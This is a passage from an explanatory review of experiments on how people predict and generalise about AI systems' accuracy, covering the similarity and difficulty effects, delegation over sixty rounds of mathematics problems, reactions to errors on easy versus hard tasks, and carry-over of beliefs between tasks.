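Knowing whether two questions share a task raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.69, as expected from the similarity effect. But this cue helps much more after right answers than after wrong ones. After right answers, same-task pairs were 36 percentage points more common among the pairs that changed beliefs than among the rest, compared with 11 points after wrong answers. Each gap is calculated from the corresponding AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, which works for a yes-or-no cue like this one.

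A success therefore seems to raise expectations mainly for the same kind of task, while a failure lowers them more widely. People were still selective after failures, since BERT could predict fairly well from the text how their beliefs changed. In one example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to a chemistry question would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, which belongs to a different task but has related content.

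BERT's score may overstate how well it predicts the way people generalize, because the researchers chose the 492 pairs from the two extremes of its own earlier predictions. It still did much better than GPT-4, a more capable model, which scored 0.64 after seeing ten examples of human judgments.

Difficulty also seemed to matter. BERT also predicted that a right answer to a simple question about color would not change people's beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would. Some participants gave reasons of this kind, with one writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of single examples don't always hold.

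### When a better model does worse

People's beliefs about an AI system matter because people use them to decide what work to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

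Now suppose a user correctly works out that the first model can only do arithmetic, but concludes from the second model's successes that it can do all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the first model 100 questions and it answers them all correctly. The user gives the second model 300 questions and it answers 200 correctly, so its accuracy on the questions it receives is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

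The second model still produces 100 more right answers, along with 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That might not be the case for rough notes, but it almost certainly would be for an engineering calculation.

The researchers then tested eight real models for this problem. They assumed that a person uses a model on a question whenever they think its chance of success is above some threshold. A threshold of 50% suits work where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99% suits work where it does 99 times as much harm.

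Let *b* be a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and *α* the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The belief gets *b* points if the model answers correctly and *α*(1 − *b*) points if it doesn't. Dividing the total points by the maximum possible gives a score between 0 and 1. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
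|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that people may therefore do better with a weaker model in high-stakes work.

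The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models are only 0.013 apart, compared with 0.103 at 50%. Nearly all of the score at 99% comes from questions the model got wrong, so it mostly measures how much people doubted the model on those questions. Judging from the scores, people gave every model, on average, a little over a 60% chance on the questions it failed, and GPT-4's figure was only one or two points higher than Alpaca's. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.5 at any threshold, which is better than the score for any of the eight models at 99%. The larger problem is that people overestimated every model's chances on the questions it failed.

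The beliefs in this test were also simulated, and no person judged the eight models. BERT estimated what people would believe about 500 random pairs of questions, and the simulation raised or lowered each belief depending on whether the model had answered the first question correctly. The simulated beliefs are therefore more optimistic about a model that is usually right, including on the questions it gets wrong. Real users might behave the same way, but the test doesn't show that they do. All eight models are long out of date.

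In some cases in the survey, participants became more confident after seeing Llama-2 70B answer one question correctly, but the model then failed the second. In one case, it worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of which soccer players swapped positions, then failed a problem that differed only in details such as the players' starting positions. People had good reason to think the two soccer problems were alike, so the failure could have surprised even a very careful overseer.

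### Easy failures and hard successes in school mathematics

The survey by Vafa and colleagues covered many subjects but did not measure how hard each question was for people. Dreyfuss and Raux measured this for mathematics. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and gave them to adults online. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, with an average of about 40 answers per problem.

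They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. This made it a useful test case, because anyone who used human difficulty to predict its answers would make measurable errors.

The first part of the experiment measured what people expect before seeing any answers. Of the participants who passed the checks, 911 judged ChatGPT and 222 judged a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. They earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions didn't mention difficulty.

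Both groups expected less success on harder problems. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the estimated chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for another person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest, which was somewhat too optimistic for the easy problems and far too pessimistic for the hard ones.

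People may have judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a person who is good at mathematics, which could explain its gentler slope. They gave it an average chance of success of 80%, against 64% for a person. A very able student does well on hard problems too, so high expectations alone would flatten the slope, even if people fully believed that human difficulty applies to ChatGPT. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their slope for other people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

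The second part tested what people learn from one example. 809 participants judged ChatGPT and 231 judged a person. Each participant estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw a success or failure on another problem, and then estimated the chance on the hard problem again. This other problem was either very easy or very hard for people.

The ability model predicts that success on a hard problem raises people's beliefs about the AI more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy problem lowers them more than failure on a hard one. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, publicly registered both predictions the day before the experiment was due to start, so the researchers could not have fitted them to the results. Both predictions held. The table shows the size of the effects, calculated from the researchers' regression slopes and the average difficulty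 of the easy and hard problems.

| Participants judging | Final belief after a hard success, compared with an easy success | Final belief after a hard failure, compared with an easy failure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Another person | 16 points higher | 11 points higher |

For ChatGPT, all of these differences were mistaken, because its success on a hard problem was no better evidence of its ability than its success on an easy one. Participants could not have known that, and relying on human difficulty would have been sensible with a system that made more errors on problems people find harder. Current models do perform worse on some tasks that people find hard, such as the Dutch word puzzles described earlier. The experiment shows that people rely on human difficulty by default.

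The evidence on failures is weaker than the evidence on successes. Given the statistical uncertainty, the 5-point difference for ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference of this kind when 577 people decided whether to keep using a system that made errors in drawing diagrams. However, that experiment measured whether people used the system after repeated errors, not what they believed after a single error.

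Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another explanation for why difficulty mattered less after failures. People may treat problems of about equal difficulty as similar. The problem on which they had to predict the AI's performance was always hard, so success on another hard problem was both impressive and similar to what they were predicting. Failure on an easy problem was stronger evidence against the AI than failure on a hard one, but the easy problem was less similar, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

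An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people to predict the AI's performance on easy problems. Success on a hard problem should still raise their confidence more than success on an easy one if they reason from ability, but less if they reason from similarity. Raux left out easy targets because people already gave ChatGPT more than a 90% chance of solving easy problems, so their confidence had little room to rise. Using a system with a worse reputation would avoid this problem.

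### Whether people predict other people better

These habits presumably come from judging other people, where they work fairly well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Unearthing the Nature of Knowing* describes research in which people could infer how much someone else knew from a single right or wrong answer. They may have used clues such as how rare the words in a question were. Even with people, the inference had limits, since someone who knew a lot about astronomy did not necessarily know much about American history.

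Vafa and colleagues made a small direct comparison of people and language models, using high school chemistry and logical deduction. Participants saw an answer from a person or a language model, without knowing which, and predicted another answer from the same source. Human sources were right more often when participants were more confident in them. The link between confidence and accuracy was much less clear for language models.

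Participants didn't know the source of the answers, so the difference must come from the answers themselves rather than from attitudes to AI. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, Rambachan explains that language models don't "show patterns of expertise like people would". However, the human answers came from only 15 people, and two subjects are too few to support a general rule.

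Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, found a similar gap in a video game where the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. In their experiment, 119 students in Zurich played 30 rounds and then watched recordings of 20 attempts by an AI system and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped between half and three quarters of the way through, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. Some students knew whether the AI or the human was flying, and others didn't.

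| Landings | Correct predictions about the AI system | Correct predictions about the human |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successes, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failures, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The AI system and the human each succeeded in 60% of the recorded landings. The students correctly predicted the AI system's results roughly 58% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by predicting success every time. They correctly predicted the human's results roughly 67% of the time.

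This probably happened because the AI system landed in an unusual way. People tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend. The AI system, which had learned by trial and error, often came down outside the flags and slid along the ground to the middle. Someone who expects it to land as a person would is likely to think it is failing until the last moment.

The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI system, and estimated that they had got about the same number of predictions right for both pilots. Students whose own success rate at the game was 10 points higher thought their predictions were about 2 points more accurate, but their predictions were no more accurate. An accountant who oversees an AI bookkeeper might be overconfident in the same way, though that is an extrapolation from a video game and a small neural network.

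This task also differs from the manager's because the students predicted how an attempt would end from how it began, which is more like reading the first half of a translation and guessing whether the rest will be good. They received no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned to recognize a sliding landing.

People already had trouble predicting AI failures before language models became common. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), participants predicted whether a system would correctly answer questions about images, without having seen it answer any. They were right 54% of the time, while always predicting success would have been right 50% of the time. They expected the system to be good at counting, but systems of that kind counted badly. Counting objects in pictures was still one of the weaker areas for the models tested on Humanity's First Exam in 2026.

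### How the results compare with the classic effects

The similarity effect is the best supported of the classic effects in judgments of AI. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, seeing the AI succeed mostly changed people's beliefs about questions from the same task. But those tasks were benchmark categories, and the researchers did not ask participants which questions seemed similar to them. An experiment with robots fills part of that gap.

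In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people sort household and driving tasks by kind and by difficulty. Participants then watched a robot or a simulated self-driving car succeed twice or fail twice. Before and after watching, they rated from 1 to 7 their trust that it could do three other tasks. Trust changed more for tasks of the same kind as the ones they had watched. It also changed somewhat for tasks of the other kind, so watching the car park could slightly affect trust in its ability to handle a roundabout.

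The difficulty of a task also affects whether people extend their trust to another task. People who saw the car succeed at a hard task mostly trusted it with easier ones, and their trust in the new task differed from their trust in the observed task by 1.25 points on average. People who saw it succeed at an easy task were less willing to trust it with harder ones, and the average difference was 2.43 points. Similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because two tasks, such as parking in an empty lot and parking between cars, are equally similar whichever one people see first.

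This resembles the earlier finding about poodles, Dobermans and barbed wire, and the mathematics experiment suggests the same pattern. Soh and colleagues saw signs of the reverse pattern for failures, with distrust spreading more readily to harder tasks, but the result was not statistically significant. One participant reasoned that a robot that had failed to get around a stationary object could not follow a moving one.

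There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests the typicality effect or the diversity effect on people's judgments of AI performance.

To test whether typicality matters, an experimenter would have to ask about a whole category, as in the classic comparison of robins and penguins. Vafa and colleagues, like Dreyfuss and Raux, always asked participants about one further question, never about "chemistry" or "mathematics" as a whole. The participants may well have given more weight to typical questions, but the experiments weren't designed to detect this.

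Testing the effect of diverse examples requires showing people at least two. Soh and colleagues showed two, but always of the same kind and difficulty. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) tracked people's estimates of a partner's performance over a series of questions, with either a language model or another person as the partner. It explains the estimates by perceived ability and difficulty rather than by how varied the questions were.

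In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant next to a discussion of a vaccine study. For half of them, the assistant only summarized the post, while for the rest it also labeled the topics and checked the facts. People who saw all three functions were more likely to say that the assistant could do many things. They also rated it slightly more intelligent, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Trust in the assistant's ability did not reliably differ between the groups.

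The assistant with three functions offered more varied examples, but trust in its ability did not rise. This suggests that people can notice a system's range without concluding that it is competent. It is not a fair test of the diversity effect, however, because that assistant also offered more examples, and nobody told participants whether its output was correct. The questions about ability also concerned that one Reddit post, not new tasks.

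Two related lines of research address different questions. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) gives classic inductive reasoning problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models generalize and nobody judges their competence. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) shows people several examples of an image classifier's judgments, but selects them for how much they are expected to teach rather than for how varied they are.

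Vafa and colleagues leave judgments from several examples to future work. They suggest that, under certain assumptions, Bayes's rule could predict these judgments from the data on single examples. Those assumptions are hard to avoid, because we can't tell from single examples how much the evidence from two examples overlaps, and the diversity effect depends on that overlap. A correct sum and a correct algebra solution might each raise the manager's confidence in the spreadsheet formulas by ten points, but together raise it by only twelve.

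The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Some participants would see a system do two calculations correctly, and others would see it do one calculation correctly and write one good email. Both groups would then estimate its chance of translating a letter correctly. The experimenter would have to choose examples that people find equally hard, because a difference in difficulty could otherwise explain the result. Participants would also need to know how the examples were chosen, because a hand-picked pair is different evidence from a random one.

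## Experiments on repeated errors on easy and hard tasks

People who see a single AI answer judge the AI partly by how hard the question is for humans. More examples might correct this habit, since with enough of them people can count how often the system succeeds at each kind of task. When experimenters showed people dozens of results, the habit weakened, but people still drew some harmful conclusions.

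### Sixty rounds of delegation

Dreyfuss and Raux divided their school mathematics problems into two sets. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI, a version of ChatGPT, solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

Each participant went through 60 problems, 30 of each color, in random order. For each problem, they chose the AI or a random person to solve it, learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. They then made a final decision, with more money at stake, about who should solve ten problems of each color.

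The researchers also varied how they described the AI. Some participants were shown an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and example answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. Others read about a "black box", described without any reference to humans.

| Final choice | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
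| AI for the hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Anything else | 11% | 12% |

Sixty rounds were enough for most people, even in the Morgan group. The most common mistake lowered the expected score by a fairly small amount. A participant could expect 14.4 correct answers out of 20 from the best split between the AI and people, 13.2 from using the AI for everything, and 10.1 from using people for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to tempt participants to use the AI too widely.

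The mistake was also hard to detect. Participants in the Morgan group gave the AI an average of about 14 of the 30 easy problems, which left about 16 for people. With so few results, even someone who counted perfectly would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as people on the easy problems. Some of the 34% may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from an unlucky sample. Luck doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, though, because participants in the black box group saw even fewer AI results on easy problems.

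### How belief in a single ability leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who holds the ability model and assumes that human difficulty applies fully to the AI will never settle on using the AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that is the best policy.

The logistic curve from educational testing shows why. If we set people's ability at 0, their success rates imply a difficulty of −1.27 for the easy problems and 1.21 for the hard ones. Now suppose a manager starts by giving the AI only the hard problems:

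1. The AI solves 66% of them and people solve 23%. On a single scale, the AI must have the higher ability, and the curve puts it at 1.87.
2. Whoever has more ability does better at every task. With an ability of 1.87, the AI should solve 96% of the easy problems, compared with 78% for people.
3. The manager therefore gives it the easy problems as well.

A manager who starts with the easy problems makes the opposite error. The AI solves 66% of these and people solve 78%, so the manager estimates its ability at −0.60, below theirs. The manager then expects it to solve only 14% of the hard problems and stops using it altogether.

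Once the AI is doing everything, it solves 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, but the first manager still does not correct the mistake. The manager has only one number, the AI's ability, to explain both results. The best fit is about 0.9, which predicts 90% success on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones. Both predictions are wrong, but 0.9 is still above 0, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything.

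This version of the model has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the manager's decision depends only on the total score. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, the AI solves 132 and people solve 101. The manager would reject an AI that solved 30 easy problems and 60 hard ones, for a total of 90, even though it would solve far more hard problems than people do. As AI systems improve, such a manager starts using them too late and then uses them too widely.

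The proof describes where beliefs settle after unlimited evidence, but real people are less rigid. More than half of the Morgan group chose the split the theory rules out. A participant could do this just by keeping a separate tally for each color instead of one overall opinion of Morgan.

### What the participants had learned

Before, during and after the 60 rounds, participants estimated how often the AI and people would succeed. These are the average estimates in the Morgan group:

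| | Before | After | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, easy problems | 89% | 71% | 66% |
| AI, hard problems | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| People, easy problems | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| People, hard problems | 53% | 48% | 23% |

At first, participants expected the AI to do worse on the hard problems. By the end they had learned that it did about equally well on both kinds, so their estimates showed hardly any human projection on average. On the easy problems, they still overestimated the AI a little and underestimated people, so the two seemed equal to them even though people were 12 points better. Much of the remaining over-use may therefore come from difficulty telling 66% from 78% rather than from a belief about a single ability.

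The black box group ended with a clearer contrast between the AI and people on the easy problems, estimating 61% for the AI and 69% for people. But these participants had also expected less of the AI at the start (75% on the easy problems and 63% on the hard ones). When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations, the gap in using the AI for everything stayed at about 20 percentage points. The name, logo, typing and wording all changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. "Black box" may also sound less trustworthy than "Morgan".

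Participants' estimates of the AI's performance on easy and hard problems were more closely related when it was described as Morgan than as a black box, which is better evidence that the description affected projection. Before the first round, a participant who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy problems than another participant did typically rated it 4.5 points higher on hard ones. After the last round, that difference was 2.6 points. For the black box, it fell from 1.5 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants were less inclined to assume that the black box had one general ability, and experience weakened that assumption in both groups.

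Those estimates come from an earlier and larger sample of 309 people. In that sample, the black box description also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but it did not make them more likely to choose the best split. Some participants had apparently misjudged which color was harder for people because they never had to solve the problems themselves. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 117 new participants and described the two sets as "grade school" and "high school" problems. The percentages in the first table come from this repeat. The effect on using the AI for everything appeared in both samples, but the improvement from 55% to 73% appeared only in the smaller one and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

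### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

If people judge how hard a task is for an AI system by how hard it is for humans, they should lose more trust in a system that keeps failing at easy tasks than in one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues expected this result but did not find it.

In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, some in a straight line and some with a complication such as a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants predicted each result before they saw it, for a small reward. At the end, they saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

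They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents, leaving aside the effort of writing the request.

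More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The researchers had also predicted that the difference would grow with the number of errors, and it didn't.

Errors on easy diagrams did hurt participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks. This is weak evidence that people's beliefs conflicted with their behavior, because the statements were about AI in general rather than the diagram tool, and the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

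The difficulty of the diagrams the AI got wrong did seem to matter to one group. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found this while exploring the data, so it needs to be tested with new data. People who know less about AI might plausibly rely more on what they know about people.

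### Errors that nobody notices

The results of one study that led Anthis and colleagues to expect a difference have a simpler explanation than human projection. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a product, each labeled as describing a laptop or a jacket. Participants marked each label right or wrong, then estimated how many had been right.

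The researchers had first asked 54 other people to classify the sentences. Everyone got the easy ones right, such as one about pockets and a hood. About 70% to 80% got the difficult ones right, and the "impossible" ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", divided people roughly evenly. The researchers then invented three sets of labels, each with 8 errors in 30, so all three were 73% accurate. In one set the errors were on easy sentences, in another on difficult ones, and in the third on impossible ones. A different group of 45 people judged each set.

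| Where the errors fell | Estimated accuracy | Share of all labels that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 64% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 86% |

Errors on easy sentences lowered the estimates most, but people also noticed them far more often. In the first group, participants accepted 21% of the labels on the easy sentences, and 20% were correct. In the third group, they accepted 67% of the labels on the impossible sentences, although again only 20% were correct. Several said they had agreed with the label when in doubt.

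The first group's estimate was slightly above the share of labels they accepted. It should have been well below that share if an error on an easy sentence had also counted for more once people noticed it. The other two groups gave estimates below the share they accepted, perhaps because they remembered having been unsure. Hard sentences made people doubt even correct labels. When there were no errors, people estimated 95% accuracy if every sentence was easy and 82% if the sentences were mixed.

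Papenmeier and colleagues never told participants how difficult each sentence was, which labels were wrong, or that a machine had supposedly produced them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people reason from an AI system's known errors. But the office manager will also have to judge the assistant without being told which outputs are wrong. A manager who can't read Portuguese will notice a wrong date in a translated letter but miss a wrong legal term, and so may think the assistant makes only simple mistakes.

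### Why the results differ

In the experiment with single examples, seeing the AI fail an easy task left people about 5 percentage points less confident than seeing it fail a hard one. That difference would be worth 2.5 cents in bids for a 50-cent reward. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, twice that size. Given the statistical uncertainty they report, the true difference could plausibly range from 1 cent in the opposite direction to 3 cents in the expected one. Their data are therefore consistent with both an effect as large as the one in mathematics and no effect.

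Bids are also an insensitive measure of belief. Participants who saw one error watched the tool succeed 90% of the time, and those who saw five watched it succeed 50% of the time. That 40-point difference changed the average bid by only 6 cents, the equivalent of 12 points. Beliefs do affect use in other settings. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for instance, people delegated more to an AI system when they thought it was more accurate, although they revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes's rule prescribes. But if results change beliefs only weakly, and beliefs change bids only weakly, a modest difference in beliefs could easily fail to show up in the bids.

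The diagrams also covered a narrow range of difficulty. A person can draw seven connected boxes without much trouble, so an AI's failure to draw seven may be nearly as surprising as a failure to draw three. The range was wider in the mathematics experiment, where about 77% of people failed the typical hard problem on which participants saw the AI fail, compared with 9% for the typical easy one.

Anthis and colleagues propose a further explanation, which separates two properties of an uneven system. Alignment is how well the system's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about where the system will succeed. A calculator is unlike a person, but people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. Alignment helps people reach clarity from fewer examples, but they can also reach it through experience or because the pattern is obvious.

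The pattern was easy to see in the diagram experiment because participants watched the attempts roughly in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the errors came together at one end. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who noticed the opposite pattern could do the opposite. Their average bids might then be identical, even though both had learned which diagrams the tool failed on. The comparison of 23 cents with 25 cents would not show this learning, because it averages over simple and complex diagrams.

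An older experiment supports the idea that people can learn an unfamiliar pattern if it is simple. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for overriding Marvin, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made up the rule for which objects were defective, so players had no sense of their own about which objects were hard to judge that they could project onto Marvin.

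With feedback after every round, players gradually learned when to override the AI, Marvin. One player, whose Marvin was always wrong about small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that color was irrelevant. Players scored higher when one combination of features explained all the errors than when two did. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

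Clarity is therefore a plausible explanation, but the diagram experiment didn't test it, because errors on easy and hard diagrams were about equally easy to spot. The small sample and narrow range of difficulty are enough to explain the apparent conflict without appealing to clarity. Failure on an easy task probably lowers people's estimate of a system's competence somewhat more than failure on a hard one, but there is no good evidence that the difficulty of the failed tasks changes how much people use a system after they have seen it fail several times.

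### An experiment that could decide

Anthis and colleagues suggest varying how noticeable the pattern is as well as where the errors fall. They could tie the errors to something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, or scatter them at random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce use more than an unexpected one.

The design would need additions to settle the disagreement with the mathematics experiments. Half of the participants would see errors on tasks that most people fail, and half on tasks that almost everyone can do. Within each half, some would see the tasks sorted and labeled by difficulty, while others would see them shuffled and unlabeled. The experimenter would reveal every correct answer so that no error went unnoticed. Participants would then estimate the chance of success on new easy and hard tasks and bid on each one separately.

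| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human projection persists whatever the pattern | Errors on easy tasks lower beliefs about all tasks more, even with sorted tasks. |
| A clear pattern corrects human projection | Errors on easy tasks do more damage only with shuffled tasks. |
| Only clarity matters | Shuffling lowers bids, and it makes no difference where the errors fall. |
| Bids are too blunt a measure | Beliefs differ between easy and hard errors, but bids don't. |

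If bids vary as much as they did in the pilot for the diagram study, such an experiment would need about 1,400 people to detect a difference of 2.5 cents between easy and hard errors. It would need about four times as many to detect whether sorting the tasks changes that difference by 2.5 cents.

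## Experiments on carrying a judgment to a different task or system

An office manager who has watched an AI assistant do calculations for months will have formed an opinion of its accuracy. That opinion may affect what the manager expects when the assistant starts translating letters, when the firm buys a second AI product, or when the vendor replaces the assistant's model. This transfer of a belief about accuracy from one task or system to another is called carry-over. Researchers have found it between tasks and between systems, but it is harder to tell how much of it is a mistake.

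### From one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how much people's judgments of an AI system carried over between three tasks. The 240 American participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. They did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. In each round, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

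Participants carried some of their belief from one task into the next. Someone who ended one task with a belief 10 percentage points higher than another participant's typically began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. The estimate is 3 points in a statistical model that allows for some people being more optimistic about AI throughout, and 4 points in a model that doesn't.

Optimists would give high estimates in every task even if they carried nothing over. In this sample, each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence of carryover, because chance decided whether someone had just seen the AI do well or badly. The AI's accuracy in the previous task predicted starting beliefs in the next one. This effect seems to have come entirely from the opinion participants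 had formed of the AI, since accuracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for that opinion.

Biswas and colleagues also compared how fast people learned within a task with what Bayes's rule prescribes. Their benchmark treats a starting belief as an imaginary record of earlier answers. A belief of 70% could stand for a record of 5 answers or of 50, and the longer the record, the less one new answer should change the belief. To work out the record's length, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

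Take someone who starts at 70% and replies "75%" and "58%". Those replies fit a record of five answers with 3.5 right, because one more success would make it 4.5 out of 6 (75%) and one failure would make it 3.5 out of 6 (58%). The benchmark then gives the size of every later change:

change in belief = (result − current belief) / (*n* + *t*).

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the length of the imaginary record, and *t* is the number of answers the person has seen in the task so far, including the latest.

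Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the benchmark (52% in the main analysis and 47% to 49% in the others). The person in the example should end the grammar task, where the AI got three out of ten right, with a belief of 43%. If they changed their belief by only half as much as they should, they would end at about 57%. With a carry-over of 3 points in 10, they would then start the next task with a belief 4 points higher than if they had updated fully, so slow learning in one task can distort expectations in another.

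The figure of one half is uncertain. The benchmark relies on participants' replies to hypothetical questions, so the figure partly reflects people changing their minds less than they had said they would. Many replies failed consistency checks, which left only 3,430 belief changes for the main analysis. Random error in the remaining replies would tend to push the measured rate below 100% even if people updated correctly.

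### How much carry-over is right

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would judge the AI from scratch on each new task, so they count any carry-over as irrational. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes a similar argument without an experiment, calling it a "fallacy of composition" to infer broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task. That criticism is fair if someone treats the narrow success as proof. But ignoring that success is rational only if accuracy at one task is no evidence about accuracy at the other.

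The right amount of carry-over depends on how closely the two accuracies are related. In the simplest case, AI systems vary equally in their accuracy at both tasks, and a straight line describes the relation between the two. The right starting belief is then

expected accuracy at the new task + *ρ* × (belief about the old task − expected accuracy at the old task),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two accuracies across all the systems the user might be dealing with.

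Suppose the manager first expected the assistant to get 70% of calculations and 60% of translations right, and now believes that it gets 90% of calculations right. The belief about translations should stay at 60% if *ρ* is 0, but rise to 66% if *ρ* is 0.3 and to 76% if *ρ* is 0.8. A carry-over of 3 to 4 points for every 10 would be about right for some pairs of tasks, too much for less related ones, and too little for closely related ones.

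The correlation also depends on what the user already knows. A user who doesn't know whether a product runs on a leading model or an old, weak one should carry over much of their judgment from one subject to another, because leading models beat weak ones at nearly everything. If they know it runs on a leading model, they should carry over less, because models of similar quality can rank differently in different subjects.

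The experiment can't show whether participants carried over too much, because the researchers set the accuracies themselves. Each participant saw all three accuracy levels, so after the 90% task the other two averaged 45%, and after the 30% task they averaged 75%. Anyone who knew the design should have lowered their expectations for the second task by 5 points for every additional 10 points of accuracy on the first. Participants couldn't have known this, and a modest positive carry-over was a reasonable guess.

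### Whether people expect one general ability

People should be more willing to carry a judgment of an AI system from one task to another if they think its abilities are closely linked. *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI* compared how closely people think abilities are linked in AI systems and in other people. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

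To make the comparison fair, the researchers picked a language model for each topic whose score was about the same as the human partners'. The AI and human partners therefore had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

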